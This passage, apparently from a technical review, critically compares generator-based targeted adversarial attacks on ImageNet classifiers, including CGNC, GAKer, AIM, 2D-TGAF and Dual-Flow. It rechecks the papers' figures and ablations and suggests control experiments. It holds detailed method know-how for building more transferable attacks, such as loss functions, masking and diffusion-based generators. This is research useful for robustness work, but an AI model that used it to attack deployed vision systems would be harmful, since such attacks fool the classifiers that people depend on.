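The two sets of figures differ only on Inception-v4 and Inception-ResNet-v2. It looks as though Fang and colleagues measured C-GSP again on those two networks and copied the other figures. A second experiment, in the *Supplementary Material for "CLIP-Guided Generative Networks for Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attacks"*, supports this. It tests both generators on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. C-GSP's rates on those two networks are 45.3% and 36.0% from Inception-v3 and 33.2% and 18.4% from ResNet-152, all close to the lower set.

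If their copies of these two networks are harder to attack than the original ones, the lower figures are the right ones to compare with CGNC, because CGNC attacked the same copies. Chen and colleagues' table would then combine C-GSP's results on easier networks with CGNC's results on harder ones. The pattern across victims fits this explanation. With the original figures, CGNC from Inception-v3 would be 18.5 points behind C-GSP on Inception-ResNet-v2 but 11 points ahead on GoogleNet, which would be odd. This is an inference, and neither paper explains the difference.

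In the DenseNet row, Fang and colleagues list the original C-GSP paper's DenseNet-201 figures under DenseNet-121. The two networks can give quite different results. From Inception-v3, C-GSP scores 46.4% in their main comparison but 49.4% to 53.4% in their test on DenseNet-121 after JPEG compression, which should weaken a perturbation. The abstract's 21.46-point improvement for attacks transferred from ResNet-152 to DenseNet-121 therefore seems to compare CGNC on DenseNet-121 with C-GSP on DenseNet-201. CGNC reaches 82.69% on DenseNet-201, which would make the improvement 18.49 points.

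| Comparison | CGNC's lead from Inception-v3 | CGNC's lead from ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues' main test | 10.1 | 17.9 |
| Same test, original C-GSP figures | 1.7 | 11.4 |
| Same test, only the three victims without a discrepancy | 6.6 | 17.9 |
| 50,000 validation images | 9.8 | 19.7 |

The validation test is probably the best of these comparisons, because all of its C-GSP figures are new. But its C-GSP generator succeeds against its own surrogate on only 84.3% of images with Inception-v3 and 88.7% with ResNet-152, compared with 93.4% and 93.2% in the original paper. CGNC's rates on its own surrogates barely change between the two sets of images, so Fang and colleagues may have tested a somewhat weak C-GSP. CGNC leads by more than ten points in every comparison with ResNet-152 as the surrogate. With Inception-v3, its lead could be anywhere from 2 to 10 points, and is more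 likely in the upper half of that range.

### How much of the lead comes from the text

CGNC differs from C-GSP in several ways besides its use of text. Fang and colleagues trained versions of CGNC with parts removed or replaced, all with ResNet-152 as the surrogate. The table combines their two sets of results, in per cent, and includes C-GSP's original figures for comparison. The averages are calculated from the individual rates, and the DenseNet figures are for DenseNet-201.

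| Generator | VGG-16 | GoogleNet | Inception-v3 | DenseNet-201 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-GSP | 45.9 | 41.7 | 37.7 | 64.2 | 47.4 |
| CGNC, one-hot, no cross-attention | 56.55 | 51.09 | 47.44 | 74.65 | 57.4 |
| CGNC, text, no cross-attention | 56.64 | 54.29 | 49.73 | 75.99 | 59.2 |
| CGNC, one-hot, with cross-attention | 50.55 | 50.49 | 44.55 | 73.38 | 54.7 |
| CGNC, text, with cross-attention (full version) | 63.36 | 62.23 | 53.39 | 82.69 | 65.4 |
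| Full version without the purifier | 49.84 | 47.76 | 44.15 | 71.09 | 53.2 |
| Full version without the copied channels | 56.85 | 54.80 | 52.14 | 82.19 | 61.5 |

Without text or cross-attention, CGNC takes one-hot labels, as C-GSP does, and beats C-GSP by 10 points. This is more than half of its full lead. Replacing the one-hot labels with text adds 1.7 points, and the cross-attention layers add another 6.3. Several other differences could explain the 10-point gap. CGNC trains on altered copies of the photographs as well as the originals, adds the condition at several scales, and has a learning rate ten times as high (0.0002 compared with 0.00002).

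Text improves on one-hot labels more when the generator uses cross-attention. On VGG-16, text leads by 12.8 points with cross-attention, but the two are practically level without it, differing by 0.09 points, or about seven of the 8,000 trials. Cross-attention also increases text's advantage on the other victim models, though by less, from 3.2 to 11.7 points on GoogleNet, from 2.3 to 8.8 on Inception-v3 and from 1.3 to 9.3 on DenseNet-201.

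Fang and colleagues take the difference between the text and one-hot versions with cross-attention as direct confirmation that text helps. Part of that difference arises because cross-attention makes the one-hot version worse, by 6 points on VGG-16 and 2.7 on average. An attacker using one-hot labels would therefore leave those layers out. The best version with text still beats the best version with one-hot labels by 6.8 points on VGG-16 and 8.0 on average, which is a substantial gain.

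Neither the extra layers nor the text can explain this gain alone. The extra layers lowered the one-hot version's success, and Fang and colleagues' full version without the purifier, which has both text and cross-attention, does worse than every other version of CGNC. This is probably because the text embedding crowds out the photograph. Without the purifier, the generator would copy all 512 of the embedding's numbers to every position, so the photograph would occupy only three of the 515 channels at the first stage of the public code. Removing the copied channels lowers success much less than removing the purifier does, and leaves the rate on DenseNet-201 almost unchanged. The target then enters only through the cross-attention layers, so adding a single vector to every position is enough to steer the generator.

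Every version of CGNC makes ResNet-152, the surrogate, predict the target class for at least 91% of images. The versions differ mainly in how well their perturbations transfer to other models.

The choice of two cross-attention layers slightly favours the full version. Fang and colleagues tried zero to four layers with text as the condition and kept two because it worked best on VGG-16, GoogleNet and Inception-v3, which are also victim models in the main test. They report no such search for the one-hot version.

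### What eight phrases can tell a generator

A text embedding gives CGNC's generator less information about the target than it seems to, because CLIP connects the embedding of "a photo of a sea lion" with photographs of sea lions through its image encoder, which CGNC doesn't use. The generator's own layers start with random weights, so at first no direction in the 512-dimensional embedding space has any particular meaning for the generator's output. If the attacker rotated all eight embeddings together at random before training, the results should hardly change. That leaves only the lengths of the vectors and the angles between them, which for eight classes means eight lengths and 28 angles.

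CLIP gives similar vectors to phrases that go with similar pictures, so the angles between the vectors contain information about resemblance. But the eight test classes don't resemble each other much. Two are animals (the sea lion and the rock python), one is a fruit, and the other five are very different objects.

Text also doesn't let the network represent anything that one-hot labels would rule out. Eight embeddings that don't lie in a common seven-dimensional subspace can go to any eight output vectors under a suitable matrix, just as eight one-hot vectors can. (Spectral normalisation restricts this in the purifier, but not in the cross-attention layers.) The two conditions differ in how they train. Write $h_c = u_cW$ for the vector that a layer with weights $W$ produces for class $c$. If a training step aims at class $a$ and the gradient with respect to $h_a$ is $g$, plain gradient descent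 with step size $\eta$ changes the vector for another class $b$ by

$$\Delta h_b = -\eta\,(u_b\cdot u_a)\,g .$$

With one-hot labels, the product $u_b\cdot u_a$ is zero for different classes, so a step for the sea lion doesn't change the barometer's vector. Text embeddings of phrases that share a template tend to be similar, so each step moves the vectors for all eight classes in the same direction. This could help early in training, when the generator has to learn skills that all classes need, such as making a pattern visible against a busy background.

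The length of the embedding also matters. The product of a class's embedding with itself is its squared length, so one step has 100 times as much effect with a vector of length 10 as with a one-hot vector of length 1. Many optimisers rescale their steps, which would change that factor. But the one-hot version of CGNC may have done badly with cross-attention partly because its condition was too small or its learning rate was unsuitable, neither of which is related to language.

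Several controls would separate these explanations, and Fang and colleagues report none of them:

- Random dense vectors with the same lengths and about the same average similarity as the text embeddings. If they matched the text's 63% on VGG-16, the gain would come from having a dense condition.
- The same eight phrases assigned to the wrong classes, so that "a photo of a fig" means barometer throughout training. This keeps the exact set of vectors and breaks only the link between resemblance and class.
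- Embeddings from an encoder trained on text alone, to find out whether CLIP's training on pictures matters.
- Several training runs of each version with different random starts. Each rate appears as a single figure with no spread, which matters little for a difference of 12.8 points but a good deal for one of 1.7.

CGNC's perturbations offer some support for Fang and colleagues' account. When the target is a sea lion, they contain shapes that look like one, and the shapes change with the phrase. When Fang and colleagues rescaled the perturbations and fed them to three classifiers without any photograph, average confidence in the target class was higher for CGNC's than for C-GSP's. CGNC's patterns therefore seem to be more recognisable as the target. But C-GSP's patterns also resemble the target and change with the target's one-hot label, and the higher confidence could come from any of the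 differences between the two generators.

The available results don't show that text helps more when each class has fewer training examples. It would be expected to if it told the generator in advance which classes resemble each other. Fang and colleagues trained both generators on parts of the ImageNet training set, with ResNet-152 as the surrogate.

| Share of the training set | C-GSP | CGNC | Lead |
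|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 25.65 | 37.88 | 12.2 |
| Half | 28.99 | 45.79 | 16.8 |
| Three quarters | 38.21 | 51.20 | 13.0 |
| All | 40.52 | 58.40 | 17.9 |

CGNC does better with half the photographs than C-GSP does with all of them, but its lead is smallest with the least data. Its lead is also smaller with 200 target classes, at 14.7 points, than with eight. These tests compare complete generators, so some other difference that matters less when data are scarce could hide a growing benefit from text. Testing a version of CGNC with one-hot labels and 200 classes would show much more clearly whether that benefit grows.

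### Masked fine-tuning for a single class

Fang and colleagues also turn CGNC into a single-target generator by fixing the phrase to one class and training the already trained multi-target network for five more epochs with that class as the only target. They repeat this for each of eight classes, starting from the same multi-target network each time.

Plain fine-tuning helped some classes and harmed others. Fang and colleagues attribute the harm partly to perturbations that concentrate on a few regions of the image. Such a perturbation can satisfy the surrogate and fail on a victim that relies on other regions. Their remedy is to blank out randomly chosen patches of the perturbation during fine-tuning, with a mask ratio of 0.2. If $m$ is a grid with 0 in the chosen patches and 1 elsewhere, the surrogate receives

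$$x + m \odot \delta,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the two grids entry by entry. The generator can't know which patches will disappear, so it has to spread evidence for the target over the image. The everywhere attack pursues the same goal for one image at a time, by asking isolated blocks to succeed on their own.

The rates below are averages over the six black-box victims, in per cent.

| Target class | CGNC (ResNet-152) | Plain fine-tuning (ResNet-152) | Masked (ResNet-152) | CGNC (Inception-v3) | Plain fine-tuning (Inception-v3) | Masked (Inception-v3) |
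|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sea lion | 72.1 | 73.6 | 78.4 | 64.3 | 70.2 | 81.6 |
| Barometer | 46.0 | 56.4 | 63.3 | 46.2 | 61.7 | 72.2 |
| Swing | 60.1 | 71.6 | 76.1 | 47.8 | 72.4 | 81.8 |
| Pickelhaube | 51.0 | 45.8 | 56.5 | 38.8 | 48.3 | 52.4 |
| Fig | 60.6 | 70.8 | 78.4 | 60.3 | 64.4 | 77.5 |
| Combination lock | 54.8 | 59.3 | 64.2 | 52.7 | 68.1 | 73.1 |
| Hand-held computer | 47.0 | 46.0 | 49.7 | 51.1 | 42.7 | 49.1 |
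| Rock python | 75.6 | 75.4 | 84.2 | 61.6 | 56.0 | 72.2 |
| Average | 58.4 | 62.4 | 68.8 | 52.8 | 60.5 | 70.0 |

Masking beats plain fine-tuning for every class and both surrogates. It also adds more than plain fine-tuning did, except on classes such as the swing. The hand-held computer remains difficult, gaining less than three points with ResNet-152 as the surrogate and losing two with Inception-v3.

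After masked fine-tuning, CGNC also compares well with networks trained for one class from the start. From Inception-v3 it averages 70.0%, while DGTA-PI, the best of the four earlier single-target generators, averages 52.8%. From ResNet-152 its lead is only 3.4 points, and DGTA-PI does better on Inception-ResNet-v2 and VGG-16.

These results are little evidence of whether text conditioning helps. The phrase never changes during fine-tuning, so it can't give the network any new information. Text could help only by improving the weights that fine-tuning starts from. Applying masked fine-tuning to the one-hot version of CGNC would test this, but Fang and colleagues didn't do it. Masking might also improve C-GSP or TTP.

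There is some evidence that masking helps in a different generator. Liu and colleagues mask perturbations throughout training with blocks of random size and position, and report that CGNC uses fixed blocks. In their generator, with Inception-v3 as the surrogate, the average over six victims was 68.9% with random blocks and 59.7% with CGNC's masking. With ResNet-152 as the surrogate, masking with random blocks raised the average from 60.0% to 64.3%.

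### Other phrases and unseen classes

CGNC uses one template for every class. Fang and colleagues call this a limitation, because relying on the features of a "photo" might reduce transfer when the target data are stylised pictures. They suggest averaging the embeddings from many templates, such as "a sculpture of a {class}", since CLIP's creators recommend a list of eighty such templates. They also suggest prompt learning, which replaces hand-written words with vectors trained on a related task such as classification.

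The word "photo" probably doesn't matter much in CGNC. The photographs and the surrogate determine what pattern the generator learns, and the word appears in all the phrases, so it mostly adds something the embeddings have in common. Changing the template for all classes would change the angles between the embeddings a little. The word would matter if the attacker compared the embedding with images, as zero-shot classification does. An easy experiment would settle this, but no published test of CGNC with other templates seems to exist.

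The class name is a more obvious weakness. ImageNet's original list contains two classes called "crane", one for the bird and one for the machine. Plain names give both classes the same phrase and therefore the same embedding, so the generator can't target one class rather than the other. One-hot labels don't have this problem. The attacker can fix it by writing "a photo of a construction crane", but misleading names are harder to notice than exact duplicates.

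*Generative attack in complex real world scenarios*, a later paper, varies the text used to guide training. Its method, GACRS, groups texts that mention several objects and samples from the groups, so that CLIP's text branch gives the generator more diverse and relevant guidance. GACRS also moves from easier to harder images as training proceeds. It reportedly beats comparable attacks within and across domains, but the paper doesn't test whether a wider range of phrases would improve CGNC's text condition.

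The best test of what a text-conditioned generator has learned would be to give it the name of a class it wasn't trained on. A one-hot generator has no input for such a class, but CGNC accepts any phrase. An attacker could train it on some of ImageNet's classes, leaving out porcupines, and then give it the prompt "a photo of a porcupine". If victim classifiers classified the resulting images as porcupines, the generator would have learned how positions in CLIP's space correspond to visual patterns, rather than just memorising a pattern for each training vector.

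Eight training classes are probably too few to generalize to new ones. Under the update rule above, training changes the layer's response to a new phrase only by a mixture of the updates for the training phrases, weighted by their similarity to the new one. For "porcupine", this would mix the updates for "sea lion" and "rock python" with those for six irrelevant classes. With several hundred classes, the mixture could be much more useful, especially for a new class that closely resembles some of the training classes.

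Fang and colleagues report no test on class names held out of training. *Breaking Dataset Boundaries* (2025) describes existing multi-target generators as limited to the classes they were trained on, and attributes their overfitting and poor results on unseen classes to heavy reliance on class embeddings. Its own generator, CD-MTA, is conditioned on an example image of the target instead.

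## Generators guided by images and diffusion models

A photograph of a porcupine contains details that the phrase "a photo of a porcupine" leaves out, such as the pattern of the quills. Some newer generators are conditioned on such an image. Others use a diffusion model, a network trained to generate images, either to produce the condition or as the generator itself. These designs all assume that a perturbation works on an unseen classifier because it contains features of the target class that most classifiers recognise.

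### Perturbations as features of the target

Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, developed this idea for universal perturbations. They treat a classifier's logits as a vector that describes its input, and use the Pearson correlation to measure how an image and a perturbation influence each other. For two logit vectors $a$ and $b$ with means $\bar a$ and $\bar b$, the correlation is

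$$r(a,b) = \frac{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)(b_i-\bar b)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (b_i-\bar b)^2}} .$$

Suppose a photograph alone gets logits of 5, 1 and 0, a perturbation alone gets 0, 1 and 6, and the two together get 1, 1 and 5. The combined logits correlate at 0.99 with the perturbation's logits and at −0.65 with the photograph's, so the perturbation dominates.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that universal perturbations contain dominant features and that images behave like noise to them. If so, an attacker shouldn't need any particular photographs to compute one. Zhang and colleagues did make targeted universal perturbations from random images, without the original training data. (The eight target classes in the usual test also come from their paper.)

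A generator's perturbation changes with the photograph, so the conclusion may not carry over to generators. One way to check is to feed classifiers the rescaled perturbation without the photograph. Fang and colleagues did this for CGNC and reported the average confidence in the target class. Chen and colleagues tested both CGNC and Dual-Flow, their own generator built from a diffusion model, and counted how often classifiers predicted the target. The averages below, in per cent, are calculated from Chen and colleagues' results on the six black-box victims.

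| Generator | Surrogate | Perturbation alone | Perturbation added to photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CGNC | Inception-v3 | 13.8 | 52.8 |
| CGNC | ResNet-152 | 30.4 | 58.4 |
| Dual-Flow | Inception-v3 | 72.0 | 74.0 |
| Dual-Flow | ResNet-152 | 73.1 | 70.8 |

Random guessing would give 0.1%, so both generators produce patterns that other networks associate with the target. Dual-Flow's patterns are far more recognisable, and Chen and colleagues attribute its better transfer to this.

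The CGNC results fit this explanation poorly. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, VGG-16 assigns the target class to only 3.4% of CGNC's perturbations when they are rescaled and classified alone, but to 52.5% of the photographs that contain them. Either the photograph contributes much of the attack's success or rescaling makes the pattern harder to recognise. Rescaling stretches a range of 32 steps to 255, which makes the pattern about eight times stronger than in the attack.

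Comparing CGNC with Dual-Flow can't show that recognisable features cause transfer either, because the two generators differ in many other ways. A better test would use one generator and check whether the perturbations that classifiers recognise without a photograph are also the ones that succeed when added to photographs. Testing whether a perturbation still works on a different photograph would also help.

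### GAKer: aiming at classes outside the training set

If a perturbation works by carrying the target's features, a generator might learn the general skill of copying features from one image into another. It could then aim at a class it had never been trained on, given a picture of it. Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Any Target Can be Offense*, built such a generator and called it GAKer (generalized adversarial attacker). It works as follows:

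1. Pass a picture of the target through the surrogate, with the surrogate's classification layer removed. The output is a feature vector.
2. Pass this vector through a few small trainable layers that adjust its length, and insert the result into every block of the generator.
3. Let the generator turn the photograph and the inserted features into a new image.
4. Pull every pixel value back to within $\epsilon$ of the original photograph.

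The training loss compares directions in the surrogate's feature space. Write $\phi$ for the surrogate's features, $x'$ for the perturbed image, $x_t$ for the target picture, and $D$ for the cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine similarity. The generator minimises

$$L = D\big(\phi(x'),\phi(x_t)\big) + \alpha\, D\big(\phi(x'-x),\phi(x_t)\big), \qquad \alpha = 0.5 .$$

If the perturbed image's features have a similarity of 0.8 to the target's, and those of the perturbation alone have a similarity of 0.4, the loss is 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.5. This loss requires only a picture of each target, not the label that cross-entropy would require. The second term also trains GAKer directly for the perturbation-alone test, since it rewards perturbations that resemble the target even when they are not added to the photograph.

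Sun and colleagues split ImageNet into 200 known classes, which they used as targets in training, and 800 unknown classes, which they kept for testing. They used the 325 pictures that were easiest for a classifier in each known class. For each unknown class, they picked ten fairly clear pictures and drew one at random for each attack.

They compared GAKer with C-GSP, which takes one-hot labels; ESMA, which learns a vector for each class; and the iterative attack SU. The table gives averages calculated from their results over seven victim models, excluding the surrogate. The victims include two transformers and CLIP, which are harder to attack from these surrogates than most of the convolutional networks. All figures are percentages.

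| Surrogate | SU, known classes | C-GSP, known | ESMA, known | GAKer, known | GAKer, unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 41.7 | 35.6 | 56.5 | 53.3 | 12.8 |
| VGG-19 | 11.9 | 15.4 | 16.3 | 16.0 | 5.5 |
| DenseNet-121 | 31.8 | 29.8 | 24.5 | 44.9 | 12.5 |

GAKer does generalise to new classes. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, it hits an unknown target on VGG-19 for 26.0% of images, though only 5.9% on Inception-v3. (The paper's text gives 41.69% for VGG-19, but that is the white-box rate on ResNet-50.)

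Sun and colleagues report that GAKer outperforms C-GSP by about 14.13 points on unknown classes. C-GSP has no trained input for an unknown class and scores about 0.1%, the same as chance, so the gain is almost exactly GAKer's own average, which also includes the white-box results.

SU would be a harder baseline to beat. It optimises each image separately, so its results don't depend on whether a generator has trained on the target class. SU's averages on the known classes are two to three times GAKer's averages on the unknown ones. An attacker whose surrogate has a label for the new class would probably do better with SU, but would have to optimise every image.

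Sun and colleagues report in their abstract that GAKer gains about 4.23 points over other generators on known classes, while their main text gives gains of 10.5 points over C-GSP and 5.47 over ESMA. TTP, which needs a separate generator for each class, beat GAKer by 3.3 points on the ten classes they tested. Counting that last margin as negative, the three average 4.2, which may explain the figure in the abstract. ESMA trails GAKer only when DenseNet-121 is the surrogate, and does slightly better than GAKer with the other two surrogates.

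Success on unknown classes rose with the number of training classes, as one would expect if the generator has to learn a general rule. It was low with 10 or 50 training classes. With 500, the white-box rate reached 49.45%, compared with 41.69% for the 200 used in the main test. Sun and colleagues judged this improvement too small to justify the extra training.

Varied classes and clear pictures also helped. In attacks from ResNet-50 to ResNet-152, choosing known classes with the most dissimilar features raised success on those classes by 16.5 points over choosing them at random. This agrees with C-GSP's practice of grouping dissimilar classes together. Using all 1,300 pictures of each class was slightly worse than using the easiest 325, probably because the rest included blurred or partly hidden objects.

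The surrogate learned all 1,000 ImageNet classes before the attack, including those unknown to the generator. Its features already separate porcupines from other animals, so GAKer only has to learn to reproduce those features. A class that the surrogate had never seen would be a harder test of Sun and colleagues' claim that the method can aim at any target. GAKer's success rate also varies greatly among the 800 unknown classes and is very low for some of them, even on the surrogate.

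### AIM: a guiding image inside the generator

Li, Ma and Jiang (2025), in *AIM*, also give the generator a picture of the target, which they call the guiding image. Their semantic injection module uses the picture directly, without passing it through the surrogate first. The module shrinks the picture to the size of a layer's feature grid, and convolutions turn it into two grids, a scale $\alpha$ and a shift $\beta$. It then changes the layer's features $h$ to

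$$h' = (1+\alpha)\,h + \beta .$$

A feature value of 2 with a scale of 0.5 and a shift of 1 becomes 4. If the scale and shift are both zero, the value doesn't change. The scale and shift grids have their own values at each position, so the layout of the guiding image can affect the layout of the perturbation, which isn't possible with a class vector copied to every position.

AIM's training loss has two parts. The logit contrastive loss compares the surrogate's logits $z$ for the perturbed image $x'$, the guiding image $x_g$ and the clean image $x$:

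$$L_{\text{logit}} = \tfrac12\,\|z(x')-z(x_g)\|^2 + \tfrac12\,\max\big(0,\ m-\|z(x')-z(x)\|\big)^2 .$$

The first term pulls the perturbed image's logits towards those of the guiding image. The second pushes them away from the clean image's logits until the distance reaches the margin $m$, which Li and colleagues set to 0.2. This margin is very small for a vector of 1,000 logits, since changing every logit by only 0.1 gives a distance of 3.2. The second term therefore probably has almost no effect after the start of training.

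The mid-layer similarity loss does the same for features from a middle layer $\ell$ of the surrogate, which should depend less on its particular class boundaries:

$$L_{\text{mid}} = \cos\big(f^{\ell}(x'),f^{\ell}(x)\big) - \cos\big(f^{\ell}(x'),f^{\ell}(x_g)\big).$$

It falls as the perturbed image becomes less like the clean image and more like the guiding image. The full loss is the sum of the two parts.

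Li and colleagues tested AIM on three target classes: great grey owl, goose and French bulldog. They appear to have trained a separate generator for each class, as in the single-target attacks. If so, the guiding image only supplies a different example of the same class each time and doesn't determine which class the generator targets.

With ResNet-152 as the surrogate, AIM averages 75.7% over six other convolutional networks, compared with 51.8% for TTP, 48.3% for GAP and 48.0% for CD-AP. These averages were calculated by removing the surrogate from the published ones. TTP may have done unusually badly here. It reaches 29.9% on VGG-16, whereas Fang and colleagues report 62.8% for the same pair of networks, though with other target classes. Li and colleagues trained their own generator for one epoch. If they did the same for TTP, which originally trained for 20, the comparison would be unfair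 to TTP.

AIM works best with both parts of its loss. Averaged over all ten test networks, including transformers and the surrogate, its success rate is 16.5% with the logit loss alone, 42.1% with the mid-layer loss alone and 61.5% with both. With only the mid-layer loss, AIM does no better than TTP, which gets 42.6% on the same networks, even though AIM's generator has the guiding image.

This leaves the module's contribution unclear. An attacker could compute both losses without giving the generator the guiding image, just as TTP uses target pictures only in its loss. Li and colleagues don't report such a version. The choice of guiding image does affect the results, however. For the owl, hand-picked images raised the average over convolutional networks from 74.6% to as much as 82.5%, while choosing images by their CLIP score lowered it to about 67%. As in GAKer, a clear and typical picture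 of the target works best.

### 2D-TGAF: a condition with two dimensions

An attacker can avoid collecting images of the target class by using a diffusion model to produce an image-like representation from the class name. In 2D-TGAF, Liu and colleagues condition the generator on a grid of internal values from Stable Diffusion 2, a public text-to-image model. They chose a grid because they believe one-dimensional conditions, such as one-hot labels and CLIP embeddings, lose the target's details and layout.

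Liu and colleagues consider both the quality of the target features in a perturbation, meaning how complete they are, and their quantity, meaning how much of the image they cover. They observed that when C-GSP and CGNC target "barometer", the perturbations leave out the pointer and the scale markings, and that when the target is "fig", the pattern gathers near the edges of the image. A victim model may rely on the missing details, or mainly on a part of the image where the pattern is absent.

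Liu and colleagues offer two demonstrations on ResNet-152. Masking the buttons in a picture of a trench coat made the network label it a lab coat, and adding more sea lion features raised the probability of "sea lion". These results are plausible but prove little about transfer, because they are individual examples on one network and the trench coat is an ordinary photograph, not a perturbation. A proper test would measure the quality and quantity of features in many perturbations and check whether either predicts success on unseen networks.

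#### How the diffusion model supplies the condition

A diffusion model learns from pictures that gradually turn into noise. At each step the training procedure shrinks the picture $x_{t-1}$ slightly and adds a little random noise $\eta$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{1-\beta_t}\;x_{t-1} + \sqrt{\beta_t}\;\eta .$$

With $\beta_t = 0.02$, each value keeps 99% of its size and gains noise with a standard deviation of 0.14. After many steps, almost nothing of the picture is left. A network learns to undo these steps, so it can start from pure noise and remove it gradually to produce a new picture. A text embedding steers this process towards a picture that matches the phrase.

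Stable Diffusion generates a compressed version of the picture, called a latent, and decodes it into pixels only at the end. 2D-TGAF generates a latent from the class name and uses it without decoding it. This latent has 4 channels on a 64 by 64 grid, or 16,384 numbers, 32 times as many as CGNC's text embedding. A convolution and pooling then fit it to the size of the photograph's encoded features.

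The generator combines the two grids in two stages. It first stacks their channels and mixes them at each position with a convolution. It then applies channel attention, which scales whole channels up or down, followed by self-attention within the photograph's grid and cross-attention from that grid to the target's. The target grid supplies a key for each of its positions, so one part of the photograph can draw on the barometer's pointer and another on its rim. CGNC's cross-attention has only one key, so every position receives the same vector.

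Liu and colleagues mask the perturbation throughout training to increase the quantity of features. They divide it into an irregular 3 × 3 grid and set two randomly chosen blocks to zero.

#### Results and the effect of the latent

Under the eight-class protocol, 2D-TGAF beats CGNC by an average of 16.1 points across the six victim models when the surrogate is Inception-v3, and by 5.9 points when it is ResNet-152. Its white-box rates of about 98% are two points higher than CGNC's.

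Liu and colleagues also trained a version that replaces the latent with CLIP embeddings and keeps the rest of the design. The averages below, in per cent, are calculated from their results.

| Version | From Inception-v3 | From ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|
| CGNC | 52.8 | 58.4 |
| 2D-TGAF with CLIP embeddings | 62.7 | 59.9 |
| 2D-TGAF without the training mask | – | 60.0 |
| 2D-TGAF, full version | 68.9 | 64.3 |

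With Inception-v3, the mask and the new architecture account for 9.9 points of the lead over CGNC, and the latent accounts for 6.3. With ResNet-152, the latent without the mask gains 1.6 points over CGNC, and the mask without the latent gains about the same. Together they gain 5.9 points, so each seems to make the other more useful.

The latent may help for reasons other than its two-dimensional form. A single CLIP embedding gives the cross-attention only one key, so replacing the latent with it also disables part of the network. The latent is also a much larger input. Testing a grid of fixed random numbers for each class, with the same size and shape as the latent but no image content, would show how much the content matters.

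If the latent for each class stays the same throughout training, an eight-class generator receives only eight different conditions and could memorize a pattern for each, as CGNC could with its eight phrases. If the latent comes from new noise each time, the generator receives many versions of the target and would be more likely to learn what the grid depicts.

### Dual-Flow: a diffusion model as the generator

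Dual-Flow makes fuller use of the diffusion model by turning it into the generator. A diffusion model can run without adding random noise, as a flow. For a picture $x$ at time $t$, with condition $c$, the network then outputs a velocity $v$, and the picture changes according to

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = v(x,t,c).$$

Time 0 is a clean picture and time 1 is pure noise. The path is deterministic, so the same start leads to the same end. A computer follows it in small steps, adding the velocity times the step length at each one.

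The attack starts with a forward flow. Chen and colleagues run the original Stable Diffusion model, with velocity $v_\phi$ and an empty phrase, from time 0 to time 0.25 in six steps. The photograph becomes a slightly noisy intermediate version. The reverse flow then takes six steps back with a modified network, $v_\theta$, which also receives the target class. With $s = 0.25/6$ for the step length, each forward and each reverse step is

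$$x_{t+s} = x_t + s\,v_\phi(x_t,t,\varnothing), \qquad x_{t-s} = x_t - s\,v_\theta(x_t,t,c).$$

Using the original network and the empty phrase in both directions would roughly reconstruct the photograph. Using the modified network on the way back instead produces an image that keeps the photograph's layout and colours but looks more like the target. The changes often far exceed the perturbation budget, so a final step clips every pixel value to within 16 of the original.

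Before clipping, other classifiers assign the target class to about 94% of the images. This high rate is less impressive because the network can draw the target when the perturbation has no limit. After clipping, enough of the drawing remains for the attack to succeed more than 70% of the time.

#### Training the reverse flow

The attacker doesn't retrain all of Stable Diffusion. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes each original weight matrix $W$ and adds the product of two thin matrices:

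$$W' = W + BA .$$

Dual-Flow uses a rank of 16, so adapting a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix takes 32,000 trainable numbers, compared with a million in the original. The modified network starts as a copy of Stable Diffusion and can change only in limited ways.

Chen and colleagues call their procedure cascading distribution shift training. For each photograph, they draw a target class and run the forward flow. At every reverse step they then do the following:

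1. Compute the velocity and move the image one step back.
2. Estimate the final image by continuing in a straight line to time 0: $\hat x_0 = x_t - t\,v_\theta(x_t,t,c)$.
3. Clip this estimate to the perturbation budget and feed it to the surrogate.
4. Compute the cross-entropy for the target and update the LoRA weights.

The next step starts from the image the network has just produced, so the network trains on the kind of intermediate images it will process during an attack, including the effects of its own earlier steps. Ordinary diffusion training instead adds random noise to clean pictures, so its training images never contain those effects.

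Chen and colleagues prove that an update at one step can't raise the loss at the next, provided the steps are small enough and all the functions are smooth. The proof doesn't guarantee much about a flow with only six steps and hard clipping, so their experiments give better support. With ResNet-152 as the surrogate, cascading training averages 70.8% over the six victims. A version that adds random noise at time 0.25 and then runs the reverse flow reaches at most 46.0%, and one that adds noise at random times during training reaches at most 33.0%.

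How the budget is enforced also matters. With clipping, only changes within the limit affect the weights. When Chen and colleagues replaced clipping with a penalty on the network for leaving the original path, the average fell to 56.1%.

#### How the class enters, and the main results

Stable Diffusion receives the target as a CLIP embedding of the same phrase that CGNC uses. CGNC's cross-attention layers start with random weights, but Stable Diffusion's have already been trained to draw what a phrase describes, so they associate "sea lion" with the animal's appearance before the attacker's training begins.

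The table compares the three multi-target generators under the eight-class protocol, with results in per cent. The surrogate is in brackets, and asterisks mark white-box results, which are not included in the averages.

| Victim | CGNC (Inception-v3) | 2D-TGAF (Inception-v3) | Dual-Flow (Inception-v3) | CGNC (ResNet-152) | 2D-TGAF (ResNet-152) | Dual-Flow (ResNet-152) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
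| Inception-v3 | 96.0* | 98.2* | 90.1* | 53.4 | 62.6 | 69.6 |
| Inception-v4 | 59.4 | 72.5 | 77.2 | 51.5 | 62.4 | 71.9 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 48.1 | 63.2 | 66.8 | 34.2 | 44.0 | 56.1 |
| ResNet-152 | 42.5 | 61.9 | 77.1 | 95.9* | 97.8* | 92.4* |
| DenseNet-121 | 63.0 | 78.3 | 82.6 | 85.7 | 87.9 | 85.7 |
| GoogleNet | 51.3 | 66.9 | 73.0 | 62.2 | 63.5 | 73.7 |
| VGG-16 | 52.5 | 70.6 | 67.1 | 63.4 | 65.2 | 67.6 |
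| Average | 52.80 | 68.91 | 73.96 | 58.40 | 64.28 | 70.76 |

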